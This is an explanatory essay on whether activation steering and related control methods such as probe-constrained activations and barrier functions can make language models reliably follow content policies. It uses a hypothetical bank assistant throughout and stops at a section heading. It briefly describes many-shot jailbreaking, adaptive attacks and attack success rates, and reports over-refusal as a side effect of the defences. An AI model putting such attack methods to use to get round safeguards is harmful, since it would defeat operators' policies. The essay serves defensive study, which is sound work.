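# Can activation steering make language models follow explicit content policies?

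## What a content policy demands and what activation steering does

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. In the usual form, an engineer adds a constant list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one point in the computation, and the model becomes more likely to, for example, refuse requests or flatter its users. A content policy is a written rule that defines which requests or outputs it covers and what the model must do with them. Companies that offer chatbots write many such rules, and steering would be a cheap way to make a model follow them if it worked.

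### How a model gets from a prompt to a refusal

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 40 layers, and each activation has 5,120 numbers.

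After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Steering affects the text only by changing these probabilities. A refusal is therefore a sequence of likely tokens. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.9 as the opening word and the software samples from the probabilities without adjusting them, about one reply in ten will open with a different word.

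### Coverage, response and exceptions

A usable policy has more structure than a prohibition. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a model that classifies text under any policy an operator supplies, recommends including an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and examples close to the boundary. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The guide's sample policy for teenagers prohibits urging someone to try the "Benadryl challenge" but allows asking why it is dangerous, although both messages name the same drug and stunt.

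Any such policy has three parts. Its coverage is the set of inputs it applies to. Its response is what the model must do with those inputs, which need not be a flat refusal. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, refers to categories of instruction "that require refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). Its exceptions are the similar cases that the model should still handle normally.

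A hypothetical bank might forbid its customer assistant to give individual investment advice but let it explain what a fund is. If a customer asks for advice, the assistant must decline and offer an appointment with an adviser. Similar rules exist in practice. Sherwood News' *Step aside Asimov, here are OpenAI's 50 laws of robotics* lists "Provide information without giving regulated advice" among OpenAI's rules for its models. OpenAI's terms of use, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, also forbid "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is involved, though that clause binds users, not the model.

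The bank's rule covers "Should I move my savings into your index fund?" but makes an exception for "What is an index fund?" A customer who writes "I'm 62 with £40,000 in cash, how do people like me usually split it between shares and bonds?" is somewhere in between, and the bank would have to decide. All three questions are about investing, so a mechanism that applies the rule can't rely on topic alone. It has to detect whether a full answer would recommend something to this particular customer.

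### The steering procedure

The basic method of activation steering has changed little since 2023, when Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues described it clearly in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

1. *Collect contrasting examples.* Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers. In one copy the text ends with the letter of the answer that shows the wanted behaviour, in the other with the letter of its opposite. For the bank, one letter would stand for declining to recommend a fund and the other for recommending it.

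2. *Take the mean difference.* The researcher runs the model on both copies, records the activation at the answer letter, subtracts one from the other and averages over all N pairs:

   v = (1/N) Σ [ a(question, wanted answer) − a(question, opposite answer) ]

Here a(·) is the activation at a chosen layer and v is the steering vector. Both copies contain the same question, so most of what is specific to that question cancels out.

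3. *Choose a layer and a strength.* Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with multipliers of −1 and +1 and compared the effects on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours did best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. Larger multipliers made the model's free text worse, so they kept to a limited range.

4. *Add the vector.* While the model answers a new request, the software replaces each activation h at that layer with

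   h' = h + αv

   where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

If each activation had only two numbers, and the refusing examples averaged (3, 1) and the complying ones (1, 2), then v would be (2, −1). For a new request with h = (1.5, 2) and α = 0.5, the next layer would receive (2.5, 1.5) instead of h. A request already at (3, 1), the average of the refusing examples, would be shifted by the same amount. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of plain addition, because the method ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the strength alone may not determine what the model does.

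Studies differ in where they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it only at positions after the user's prompt, while *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes adding a refusal vector at every position. A vector can also be made without a dataset. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for the word "weddings" and added the result to GPT-2-XL, a small model by today's standards. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector.

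The effect on refusal was smaller. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to the refusing answer, which was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the unsteered average was 0.63, and adding the sycophancy vector lowered it slightly, to 0.60. The same study had GPT-4 rate free-form answers, and by those ratings all seven behaviours moved in the intended direction. Steering therefore changes behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change can depend on how one measures it.

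The usual explanation for why adding a vector can steer a model sensibly is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes concepts as directions in the space of its activations. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) review considerable evidence for it, including findings that simple linear classifiers can recover grammatical categories, named entities and something like truthfulness from activations. They also stress that it remains a hypothesis. The evidence that some features are linear is much better than the evidence that all of them are, and models seem to encode some things, such as the state of a board during a game, in a non-linear way. Refusal seems to be close enough to a direction for steering to work on it. The bank's rule depends on the concept of "advice to this particular customer", and whether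 that is a direction too is an open question.

The formula h' = h + αv represents a policy's response, as v, but not its coverage or exceptions. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) show the consequence in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. With a refusal vector added, Qwen 1.5 Chat, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their remedy, conditional steering, applies the vector only when a test on the activations indicates that the input falls under the rule.

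### When a control counts as enforcement

Computer security has a stricter vocabulary for rules and mechanisms than machine learning does. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, required enforcement mechanisms to be sound and transparent. A mechanism is sound if every observable output obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves behaviour that already obeys the rule unchanged. They point out that a mechanism that always outputs nothing can enforce any rule, but not usefully, and Schneider makes a related point about enforcing a stricter rule than intended. A bank assistant that declines every question about money is sound in this way but not transparent, because it also declines questions that the policy's exceptions allow.

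Steering has no watching step of this kind, so an operator who wants to inspect the output has to add one, for instance a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) or a text monitor (a separate model that reads prompts and responses). The classical definitions can't be fully met here, though, because they assume a program that can decide whether a given run breaks the rule. That is easy to decide for one of Schneider's examples, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, but nobody has such a program for "individual investment advice", only human and machine judges who make mistakes.

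It therefore seems reasonable to tolerate some failures, as long as their number is specified. Enforcement then means preventing violations of a rule, with a stated bound on failure and stated conditions under which the bound holds. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the unsteered model breaks the rule on input x, and p(x) the same probability with steering. People who report that steering "works" may be making any of four claims.

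| Claim | In symbols | What it means for the bank | Enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better average | mean of p(x) < mean of p₀(x) | Over a set of test questions, the assistant gives advice less often than before | No |
| Better on every input | p(x) < p₀(x) for every x with p₀(x) > 0 | Every question that could draw advice is now less likely to | No |
| Bound for a stated distribution | mean of p(x) ≤ ε for x drawn from D | Among requests like last month's, at most a share ε draw advice | Yes, for D only |
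| Bound for all inputs | p(x) ≤ ε for every x | However a customer words the request, the chance of advice is at most ε | Yes |

Average results can improve even if results on some inputs get worse, as long as others improve by more. For an engineer comparing two versions, improvement on every input is a much stronger result, but it still doesn't limit how often the model breaks its policy. If steering lowers the chance that each request for forbidden advice succeeds from 80% to 60%, it has helped on every such request, but the assistant still breaks its rule more often than not.

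A bound for a stated distribution of requests may be all an operator needs for many ordinary products. It no longer applies when the requests change, either because the bank launches a new product or because some customers start looking for wording that gets past the control. Only a bound for all inputs covers such deliberate attempts. Either bound must be small to be useful, and neither limits over-refusal, which is the refusal of requests that the policy permits, such as a customer's question about what a fund is. Over-refusal needs a separate figure.

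### What a test with no violations can establish

Suppose the bank draws 1,000 requests for advice at random from its logs, runs the steered assistant on each and finds no violation. The true violation rate π need not be zero. If it were π, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − π)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the largest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − π)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives π = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

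Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers harm, and warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. For the bank, the upper limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 violations per million requests. If customers ask for advice 200,000 times a year, the bank could still have nearly 600 violations a year despite the clean test. With a test of 50 questions, the size of the held-out sets in the Llama 2 experiments, the upper limit would be almost 6%. To lower the limit to one in a million, the bank would need about three million tests without a failure.

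The calculation also depends on three assumptions that are easy to break. The first is that the cases are independent. If the 1,000 requests are fifty rewordings each of 20 questions, and rewordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample may be closer to 20 and the limit closer to 14%. The second is that the judge detects violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a report with zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. A judge that misses half of all violations at random doubles the bank's limit to 0.6%. The third is that the test requests played no part in building the intervention. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer by its effect on the held-out questions and appear to report results on the same questions. This is a sensible way to find a good layer, but it probably makes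 the reported results look slightly better than they should.

Even when all of this is in order, the bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. Running more tests can't extend it to all inputs, because the untested wordings include the ones an adversary would look for.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that steering changes how likely a model is to comply with a policy but does not guarantee compliance. In the table's terms, steering can improve the average but provides no bounds. Many people in the field would accept something like this. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that steering vectors "are not automatically reliable" and may fail, weaken or reverse on some inputs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) adds that steering rarely changes only the intended behaviour. *Where Steering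 Signals Come From* (2026) presents its experiments as controlled diagnostics, not a recipe for deployment, and recommends task-specific safety checks for practical systems. The claim could still be wrong. Steering might support a real bound under conditions that an operator can meet, or its average benefit might disappear on inputs unlike the examples used to produce the vector.

There are decent reasons to hope that steering can do more than shift the odds. If a bank puts its rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation, the rule is text like the customer's messages, and a customer can argue with it. In steering, the software adds a vector to the model's own computation at every step, and no message can remove it, though the wording of a message still changes h and so can still change the outcome. If the model really did represent "I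 should decline this" as one stable direction, an operator who controlled that direction would control something closer to the cause of the behaviour than any instruction is.

Steering is also attractive because it needs little data and computation. Turner and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two. The difference is not dramatic at this model size, but steering also saves memory because it needs no backward pass, the training step that computes how to change the weights.

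An operator can also switch a vector on or off, or change its strength, for each request without retraining. The bank could apply its rule to customers in one country and not in another, or replace the vector when the regulator changes the definition of advice. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) count this flexibility and how little data such methods need among their main advantages. They also list reliability and robustness on out-of-distribution inputs (those that differ systematically from the examples used to make the vector) among the things that must improve before the methods are usable in practice.

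## How far formal guarantees on activations extend to the text

Plain steering adds the same vector to every activation, so an operator doesn't know in advance where each activation will end up. The operator can instead use control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps aircraft and robots within set limits, to write a limit on the activation as a constraint and compute the correction that satisfies it. Researchers have applied this method to language models and proved theorems about the resulting activations, but a content policy applies to the text.

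### Control as a constraint on activations

In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) distinguish steering from control, two terms that the literature often conflates. Steering, in their usage, biases a model towards a desired result without guaranteeing it. Control enforces a constraint, with a formal guarantee that the result lies in a specified set. They call control of a model's behaviour an open problem and claim control only over its activations.

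Their method, Linear Semantic Control, starts with a linear probe at each layer. The probe computes a weighted sum w·h of the numbers in the activation h and passes it through an increasing function ν to give a score, for example an estimated probability that the text is toxic. The operator chooses the lowest and highest permitted scores. The permitted region is then the set of activations whose score lies between the two, and the task is to find a shift θ for each controlled layer that solves

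minimise Σ ‖θ‖² subject to min ≤ ν(w·(h + θ)) ≤ max at every controlled layer

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the shift. Short shifts keep the activations close to the original ones, which the authors use as a stand-in for preserving the quality of the text.

Solving this for all layers at once is impractical because each shift changes the inputs to later layers in a highly non-linear way. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore solve it one layer at a time, using the activation that reaches each layer. The shifts may no longer be the smallest possible in total, but every controlled layer still meets its constraint.

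### The smallest correction for a linear probe

Suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the probe has weights w = (3, 4). Ignoring ν, the score is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. If the permitted maximum is 5, the shift has to lower the score by 5.

Many shifts do so. Subtracting 1.25 from the second number is enough, and that shift has length 1.25. To find the shortest, note that w·θ can't exceed ‖w‖‖θ‖ in size (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Here ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so no shift shorter than 1 can work, and a shift of length 1 works only if it points directly against w:

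θ = ((5 − 10) / ‖w‖²) w = (−5/25)(3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8)

The new activation is (1.4, 0.2), and its score is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. Geometrically, the permitted region is one side of the line 3h₁ + 4h₂ = 5, and the correction is the perpendicular from h to that line.

The theorem in Cheng and Amo Alonso has the same form. When the score is too high, the best shift is

θ* = ((ν⁻¹(max) − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

When the score is too low, min replaces max, and when the score is already permitted, the shift is zero. The inverse function ν⁻¹ converts the permitted score back to the scale of w·h. For a probe that outputs a probability, a maximum of 0.01 becomes ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. In the worked example ν changes nothing, so the inverse drops out. (The paper's appendix restates the theorem without the inverse, but this looks like a slip, since the preceding step of the proof includes it.)

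Adding (−0.6, −0.8) to every activation would lower every score by 5. A score of 14 would fall to 9, which is still too high, and an activation with a score of 4 would be shifted even though its score is already low enough. The formula instead shifts the first activation by a length of 1.8 and does not change the second.

The guarantee follows from algebra, so it holds for every prompt, including adversarial ones. It ensures only that the probe's score ends up in the permitted range.

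### What happened to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, three fairly small open-weight models. They tried to reduce toxicity and negative sentiment, and to make the models continue English text in Spanish. For toxicity and sentiment, they trained the probes on 24,000 labelled texts. In the middle layers, the probes classified about 90% of held-out texts correctly for toxicity, a little over 80% for sentiment and nearly all for language.

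At every setting tested, the activations' scores moved into the permitted range, as the algebra requires. To test the effect on the text, the researchers had the models continue ten-word prompts, half of which led to toxic or negative continuations without intervention, and used an automatic classifier to judge the results. Lowering the permitted score steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative continuations in all three models, but even the strictest settings left some. Control was more complete for language, where the classifier's average probability that the continuation was Spanish reached 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma on familiar kinds of text. The researchers conclude that a linear shift may not fully control a concept even when a linear probe can read it.

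The same guarantee on activations had different effects on the text depending on which layers the researchers controlled. When they controlled only the last layer, the average probability of Spanish was between 0.40 and 0.45. When they controlled roughly the last two thirds of the layers, it was between 0.92 and 0.99. The theorem applies equally to both arrangements, and the controlled activations satisfied their constraints in both.

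The method was also tested on unfamiliar kinds of text: poems, proceedings of the European Parliament and computer code. Performance mostly held up for Llama and Mistral, which averaged 0.89 and 0.93 on code, their worst category. Gemma's average fell to 0.82 on poems, 0.61 on parliamentary proceedings and 0.29 on code, and it often wrote French or Portuguese instead of Spanish. The probes were trained only on English and Spanish sentences, so the region they marked out for Gemma may have been closer to "not English" than to "Spanish". If so, a Portuguese sentence could break the operator's rule while every controlled activation stayed in the permitted region.

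### Control barrier functions and several rules at once

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, allow the permitted region to have a curved boundary. They use a control barrier function, a tool from robotics for keeping a moving system inside a safe region. The function b gives each state of the system a number, which is positive inside the region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller then limits how fast this number may fall:

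rate of change of b ≥ −r·b

The constant r sets how fast the controller may let the system approach the boundary and how fast it must bring the system back from outside. The paper calls it α, the steering strength, but it doesn't multiply a fixed vector. With r = 0.1, b may fall by at most 0.2 per unit of time when b = 2, and by at most 0.05 when b = 0.5. When b = 0, it may not fall at all, so a system that starts inside can't cross the boundary. When b = −2, it must rise by at least 0.2 per unit of time.

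In a language model, the movement is the change in one layer's activation from one generated token to the next. When the activation leaves the permitted region, the software computes the movement that satisfies the inequality and is as close as possible to the model's own.

Nobody can write down b for harmful content, so Tran and colleagues learned it from data. They disguised 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, using nine known attack methods, and collected the models' responses. An automatic classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe, and they applied that label to the activation of every token in the response, which gave about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. They then trained four small neural networks so that safe activations would score at least zero on all four and unsafe activations would score below zero on at least one. The labels are coarse,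 because if a response begins with a harmless remark about chemistry and turns dangerous later, its opening words are also labelled unsafe.

Several rules can apply at once, for example a ban on investment advice and a ban on disclosing account details. An activation must satisfy all of them, so the lowest of the scores b₁, …, b_K matters. The minimum of several functions has corners, and the method needs a smooth function, so Tran and colleagues replace it with

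B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K))

B never exceeds the lowest score, so whenever B is at least zero, the activation satisfies every constraint. But B can be up to (ln K)/κ below the lowest score, which makes the test stricter than the constraints themselves. If two constraints both score 0.5 and κ = 1, then B = 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, which counts as a violation even though the activation satisfies both. With κ = 100, B is less than 0.01 below the lowest score.

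The theorem assumes that the learned functions are smooth, which the choice of network ensures, and that the activation moves regularly enough over one step for the difference between two consecutive activations to approximate its motion well. The authors defend the second assumption as a local approximation and don't claim that it describes a whole response. Under these assumptions, an activation inside the merged region stays inside, and the violation of an activation outside it is multiplied by at most e^(−r) at each step. This removes at least about 10% of the violation per step with r = 0.1 and about 1% with r = 0.01, so a single correction may not bring the activation into the region. Cheng and Amo Alonso's correction always does, for the simpler case of a linear probe.

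The experiments measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that obtain a prohibited answer. They used 80 harmful requests that were not used in training. The figures below are percentages, given first without the method and then with it.

| Model | Success of the nine known attacks | Success of an adaptive attack | Over-refusal | Correct answers in school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
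| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

These are very good results against the known attacks, and the side effects are small for most models. Qwen2 is an exception because its mathematics score halved, though three other methods that edit activations caused almost the same drop. However, the training data contained the same nine kinds of attack as the evaluation. Only the adaptive attack, which searches for wording that works against the defended model, was absent from training. On Gemma, none of the known attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time, with wide variation between runs.

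The strength setting, r, also has a large effect. Tran and colleagues say in their text that the main results use r = 0.01, but their fuller tables list those results under r = 0.1 for every model except Qwen2. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded against Ministral 61% of the time, compared with 20% at 0.1. On Qwen2, raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 roughly halved the attack's success rate but doubled over-refusal to 60%. This fits a theorem that describes a trade-off between alignment and helpfulness.

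To test merging rules, the researchers trained a separate barrier on Qwen2 for each of 14 categories of harm. The share of harmful responses fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier and to 0.9% with all 14 merged. This is encouraging for operators who want to add and remove rules separately. But the merged version used κ = 0.01, at which B can be (ln 14)/0.01 ≈ 264 below the lowest score, and it used r = 1. In the earlier over-refusal test, the same model at r = 1 refused 77% of permitted requests. The test of merged barriers measured only harmful responses, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests overall rather than following the 14 rules more closely.

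### From a permitted activation to a permitted answer

Suppose the bank trains a probe for individual investment advice and caps the probe's score. The cap guarantees compliance with the bank's policy only if four things are true.

| Link | What it means for the bank | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The activation lies in the permitted region | The probe's score is below the cap | Proof. It is exact for a linear probe. For barrier functions it needs the assumptions above, and an activation outside the region may only move closer |
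| The region matches the concept | A score below the cap means that the model is not about to give advice | Learning from labelled examples |
| The concept matches the written rule | The labels follow the bank's definition of advice, including its exceptions | The judgement of the people or classifiers that supply the labels |
| Later layers and sampled tokens respect the region | The rest of the computation turns a permitted activation into a permitted answer | Experiments, and a proof under a condition that rarely holds |

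The region matches the concept less closely than a probe's accuracy suggests, because a probe can detect a concept from numbers that don't cause the behaviour. In the two-number example, suppose only the first number affects whether the text is toxic, but the two numbers usually rise together. A probe with weights (3, 4) could then be accurate on ordinary text. The correction (−0.6, −0.8) would halve the probe's score, from 10 to 5, but lower the first number only from 2 to 1.4. The correction also creates an activation that the model might never have produced by itself, and that activation has no label to show what it means.

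How well the concept matches the rule depends on the source of the labels. In Cheng and Amo Alonso's toxicity and sentiment experiments, the same classifier scored the training texts and evaluated the results. Tran and colleagues also used one classifier for both, so the results show agreement with a classifier. If the bank's classifier mislabeled "What is an index fund?" as a request for advice, a probe trained on its labels would probably reproduce the error, and the test would count the resulting refusal as a success.

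Cheng and Amo Alonso prove a lemma that links activations to text. It requires the probe's score to equal the score that the output would receive after the activation passes through all the remaining layers, for every possible activation, including those that no prompt produces. They say that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. Their formula also leaves out the random choice of each token, although a policy applies to a whole answer, which the model builds from many such choices. The text so far also affects the result. The method worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute, and Gemma sometimes needed several tokens to change language.

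A violation requires at least one of the four links to fail, so its probability is at most the sum of the links' failure probabilities. For a linear probe, the proof reduces one term of this sum to zero. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 0.3%, roughly what a test on 1,000 requests can establish if it finds no violations, the bank would have to show that the other three terms add up to no more than that. A probe that misclassifies one text in ten is far too inaccurate for this. The true violation rate may be much lower than the sum, because many probe errors do no harm, but the evidence for that lower rate would come from testing the text rather than from the theorem.

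Cheng and Amo Alonso could accept most of this, because their case for the method doesn't depend on a guarantee for the text. They argue that a guarantee on activations makes interventions predictable and small. The operator sets a meaningful range of scores instead of an arbitrary multiplier, and the text changes steadily in the expected direction. Because the method leaves permitted activations alone, it largely preserved continuations that were already acceptable, while the methods that always intervene sometimes made them worse. The gap between compliance in the activations and compliance in the text also shows how far the direction found by the probe causes the behaviour.

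These seem good reasons to prefer a constrained correction to a fixed vector, but both advantages have limits. The direction of the effect is predictable, but its size isn't. For example, capping the toxicity score at 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of the answers will be toxic. And the shift is the smallest possible only for each layer separately. When the researchers controlled every layer of Mistral instead of only the last two thirds, the text became much less natural by their measure, and the probability of Spanish didn't improve.

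### Testing whether the output can be controlled at all

An operator can also start from the text and ask which outputs a control mechanism can produce. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a closed box with an input, such as a prompt or a steering vector, and a measurable output, such as the length of a sentence or whether it breaks a rule. An output value is reachable from a given opening of a conversation if some available input leads to it. A set of values is controllable if all of them are reachable from every opening, or nearly every one. If a compliant answer isn't reachable from a customer's opening message, none of the available inputs will make the bank's assistant comply there.

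The method estimates reachability by sampling. Suppose that there are N possible outcomes and that the operator is willing to ignore outcomes with a probability below q. With m independent samples, where m is at least N and

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − q)

the sample contains every outcome of probability q or more, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. For two outcomes, advice and no advice, with q = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bank needs 368 samples. If none contains advice, the bank can be 95% confident that advice has a probability below 1% under the conditions sampled. This is the earlier calculation for a test with no violations, with a correction for looking at several outcomes at once.

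Controllability takes much more computation to estimate, because the operator has to repeat the procedure for many openings and keep only the outcomes that appear for all of them. A second theorem gives the number of openings. If the operator counts an outcome as controllable even when up to 10% of openings don't lead to it, and sets both the permitted error in the estimated set and the chance of exceeding it at 5%, the number is 57. Because the confidence levels multiply, 95% confidence for each opening would guarantee only about 5% for the whole. Using 99.99% for each would raise that to 94%, but each opening would then need 986 samples, for a total of about 56,000 runs of the model.

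Cheng and colleagues applied this to prompting, not activation steering, although the framework covers both. In one experiment, they asked three small models for a story with a given degree of formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three could reach the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Even a model that can reach the full range may miss the value the user requests. The models often overshot the target despite the feedback. In a separate comparison without examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random values.

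To apply the framework to its policy, the bank would treat customers' messages as the input and test whether they can produce a prohibited answer. Like decoding methods with statistical guarantees, this avoids any assumption about what the activations mean. But Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees don't carry over to other inputs, measures or openings, so the bank's bound would hold only for a stated distribution. Changing the steering strength also changes the system being tested, so the bank would need new samples for each setting it wanted to use.

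## How steering strength changes the probability of a response

A formula linking steering strength to the probability of refusal would reduce the sampling an operator must do for each new setting. A simple one follows from how a language model turns activations into probabilities. Several research groups have derived versions of it under different assumptions, and one group uses it to argue that steering can guarantee compliance.

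### Why adding a vector shifts the odds

Before it computes probabilities, the model gives every token a score, called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Suppose that a reply can begin in only two ways, with "Sorry" for a refusal or "Sure" for compliance. Then

P(refuse) = e^(s_refuse) / (e^(s_refuse) + e^(s_comply)) = σ(s_refuse − s_comply)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters. This gap is the log-odds of refusal, the natural logarithm of P(refuse)/P(comply).

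Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation. Adding αv to that activation therefore changes the gap by an amount proportional to α:

P(refuse) = σ(z + kα)

Here z is the input's starting tendency, the gap without steering, and k is its sensitivity, the change in the gap per unit of steering strength. Each unit of strength multiplies the odds of refusal by e^k. How much this changes the probability of refusal depends on z.

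| Input | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = −1, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| z = −6, k = 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| z = −1, k = −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

An average can hide these differences. Suppose that 99 in 100 requests for investment advice have z = −1, the other has z = −6, and k is 1 for all of them. At α = 8, the bank's assistant would give advice in about 0.2% of cases. That is below the 0.3% upper limit that a test on 1,000 requests can establish when the assistant never gives advice in the test. A customer who knew the rarer wording would still get advice 12% of the time.

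The bank could remove the randomness by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The assistant would then refuse whenever z + kα is above zero, but different inputs would still need different steering strengths. With k = 1, an input with z = −1 changes from compliance to refusal at α = 1, and one with z = −6 changes at α = 6. At α = 4, the assistant would always refuse the first and never the second.

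The formula is a simplification. Engineers usually add the vector at a middle layer, and later layers transform it in ways that depend on the input, so k can vary with both the input and α. Real replies can also open in more than two ways, and one that opens with "Sorry" may still recommend a fund.

Even so, the S-shape appears in real models. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived it for a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. They then steered eleven language models towards concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. They sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength, and a judge model decided whether the concept was present. The share of completions with the concept mostly followed an S-curve. In some cases it didn't, because punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

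Unlike the probability of the concept as a whole, the probability of most individual tokens related to it rises, peaks and then falls as steering gets stronger, in both the theory and the experiments. A few tokens end up with most of the probability. If a policy prescribes a particular response, such as the bank's offer of an appointment, stronger steering could make that response rarer while still making refusals in general more common.

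### Steering combined with examples in the prompt

What customers write can also change the probability of a response. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of steering and prompting with one equation. It treats the model's output as a Bayesian calculation, in which steering changes the prior probability of a concept and examples in the prompt add evidence for it.

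Their derivation assumes the linear representation hypothesis, with roughly perpendicular directions for different concepts. Adding αd, where d is a concept's direction, then raises the log-odds of that concept by α‖d‖², whatever else the activation contains. With N examples in the prompt, the full model is

log-odds = aα + b + γN^c

where b is the starting tendency, a the sensitivity to steering and γ the weight of the evidence. The exponent c is below 1, so later examples add less than earlier ones. (The paper calls the strength m and uses α inside the exponent.)

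The log-odds cross zero, and the behaviour becomes more likely than not, at

N* = (−(aα + b)/γ)^(1/c)

As an example with invented values, let a = 1, b = −6, γ = 1 and c = 0.5. Without steering, the crossing comes at 36 examples. Steering against the behaviour with α = −4 moves it to 100, and steering towards it with α = 4 moves it to 4. In the formula, the probability rises steeply but continuously around the crossing, although the paper describes the crossing as a sudden shift between phases. In this example, the unsteered probability rises from 27% at 25 examples to 73% at 49.

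Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that fills the prompt with examples of the model giving prohibited answers. A customer of the bank, for example, might paste in a long list of invented exchanges in which the assistant recommends funds. As long as the equation holds, steering against such answers raises the number of examples an attacker needs, but enough examples can still overcome any fixed steering strength.

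Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas that the model normally avoids, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. For each persona, they used 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement, and the prompts contained up to 128 earlier answers in character. They fitted the equation's four parameters on some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossing points. The equation also predicted results well for two other small models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

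These results are impressive for such a simple equation, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many questions. The constant b replaces the separate starting tendencies of individual inputs, and those tendencies determine whether a particular customer gets advice. They also note that the equation fits averages better than raw data. It holds only for moderate steering strengths, up to about 3 in either direction for three of the personas and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond a certain strength, the probability drifted back towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. In at least one language model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

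### The theorem that a large enough vector ensures compliance

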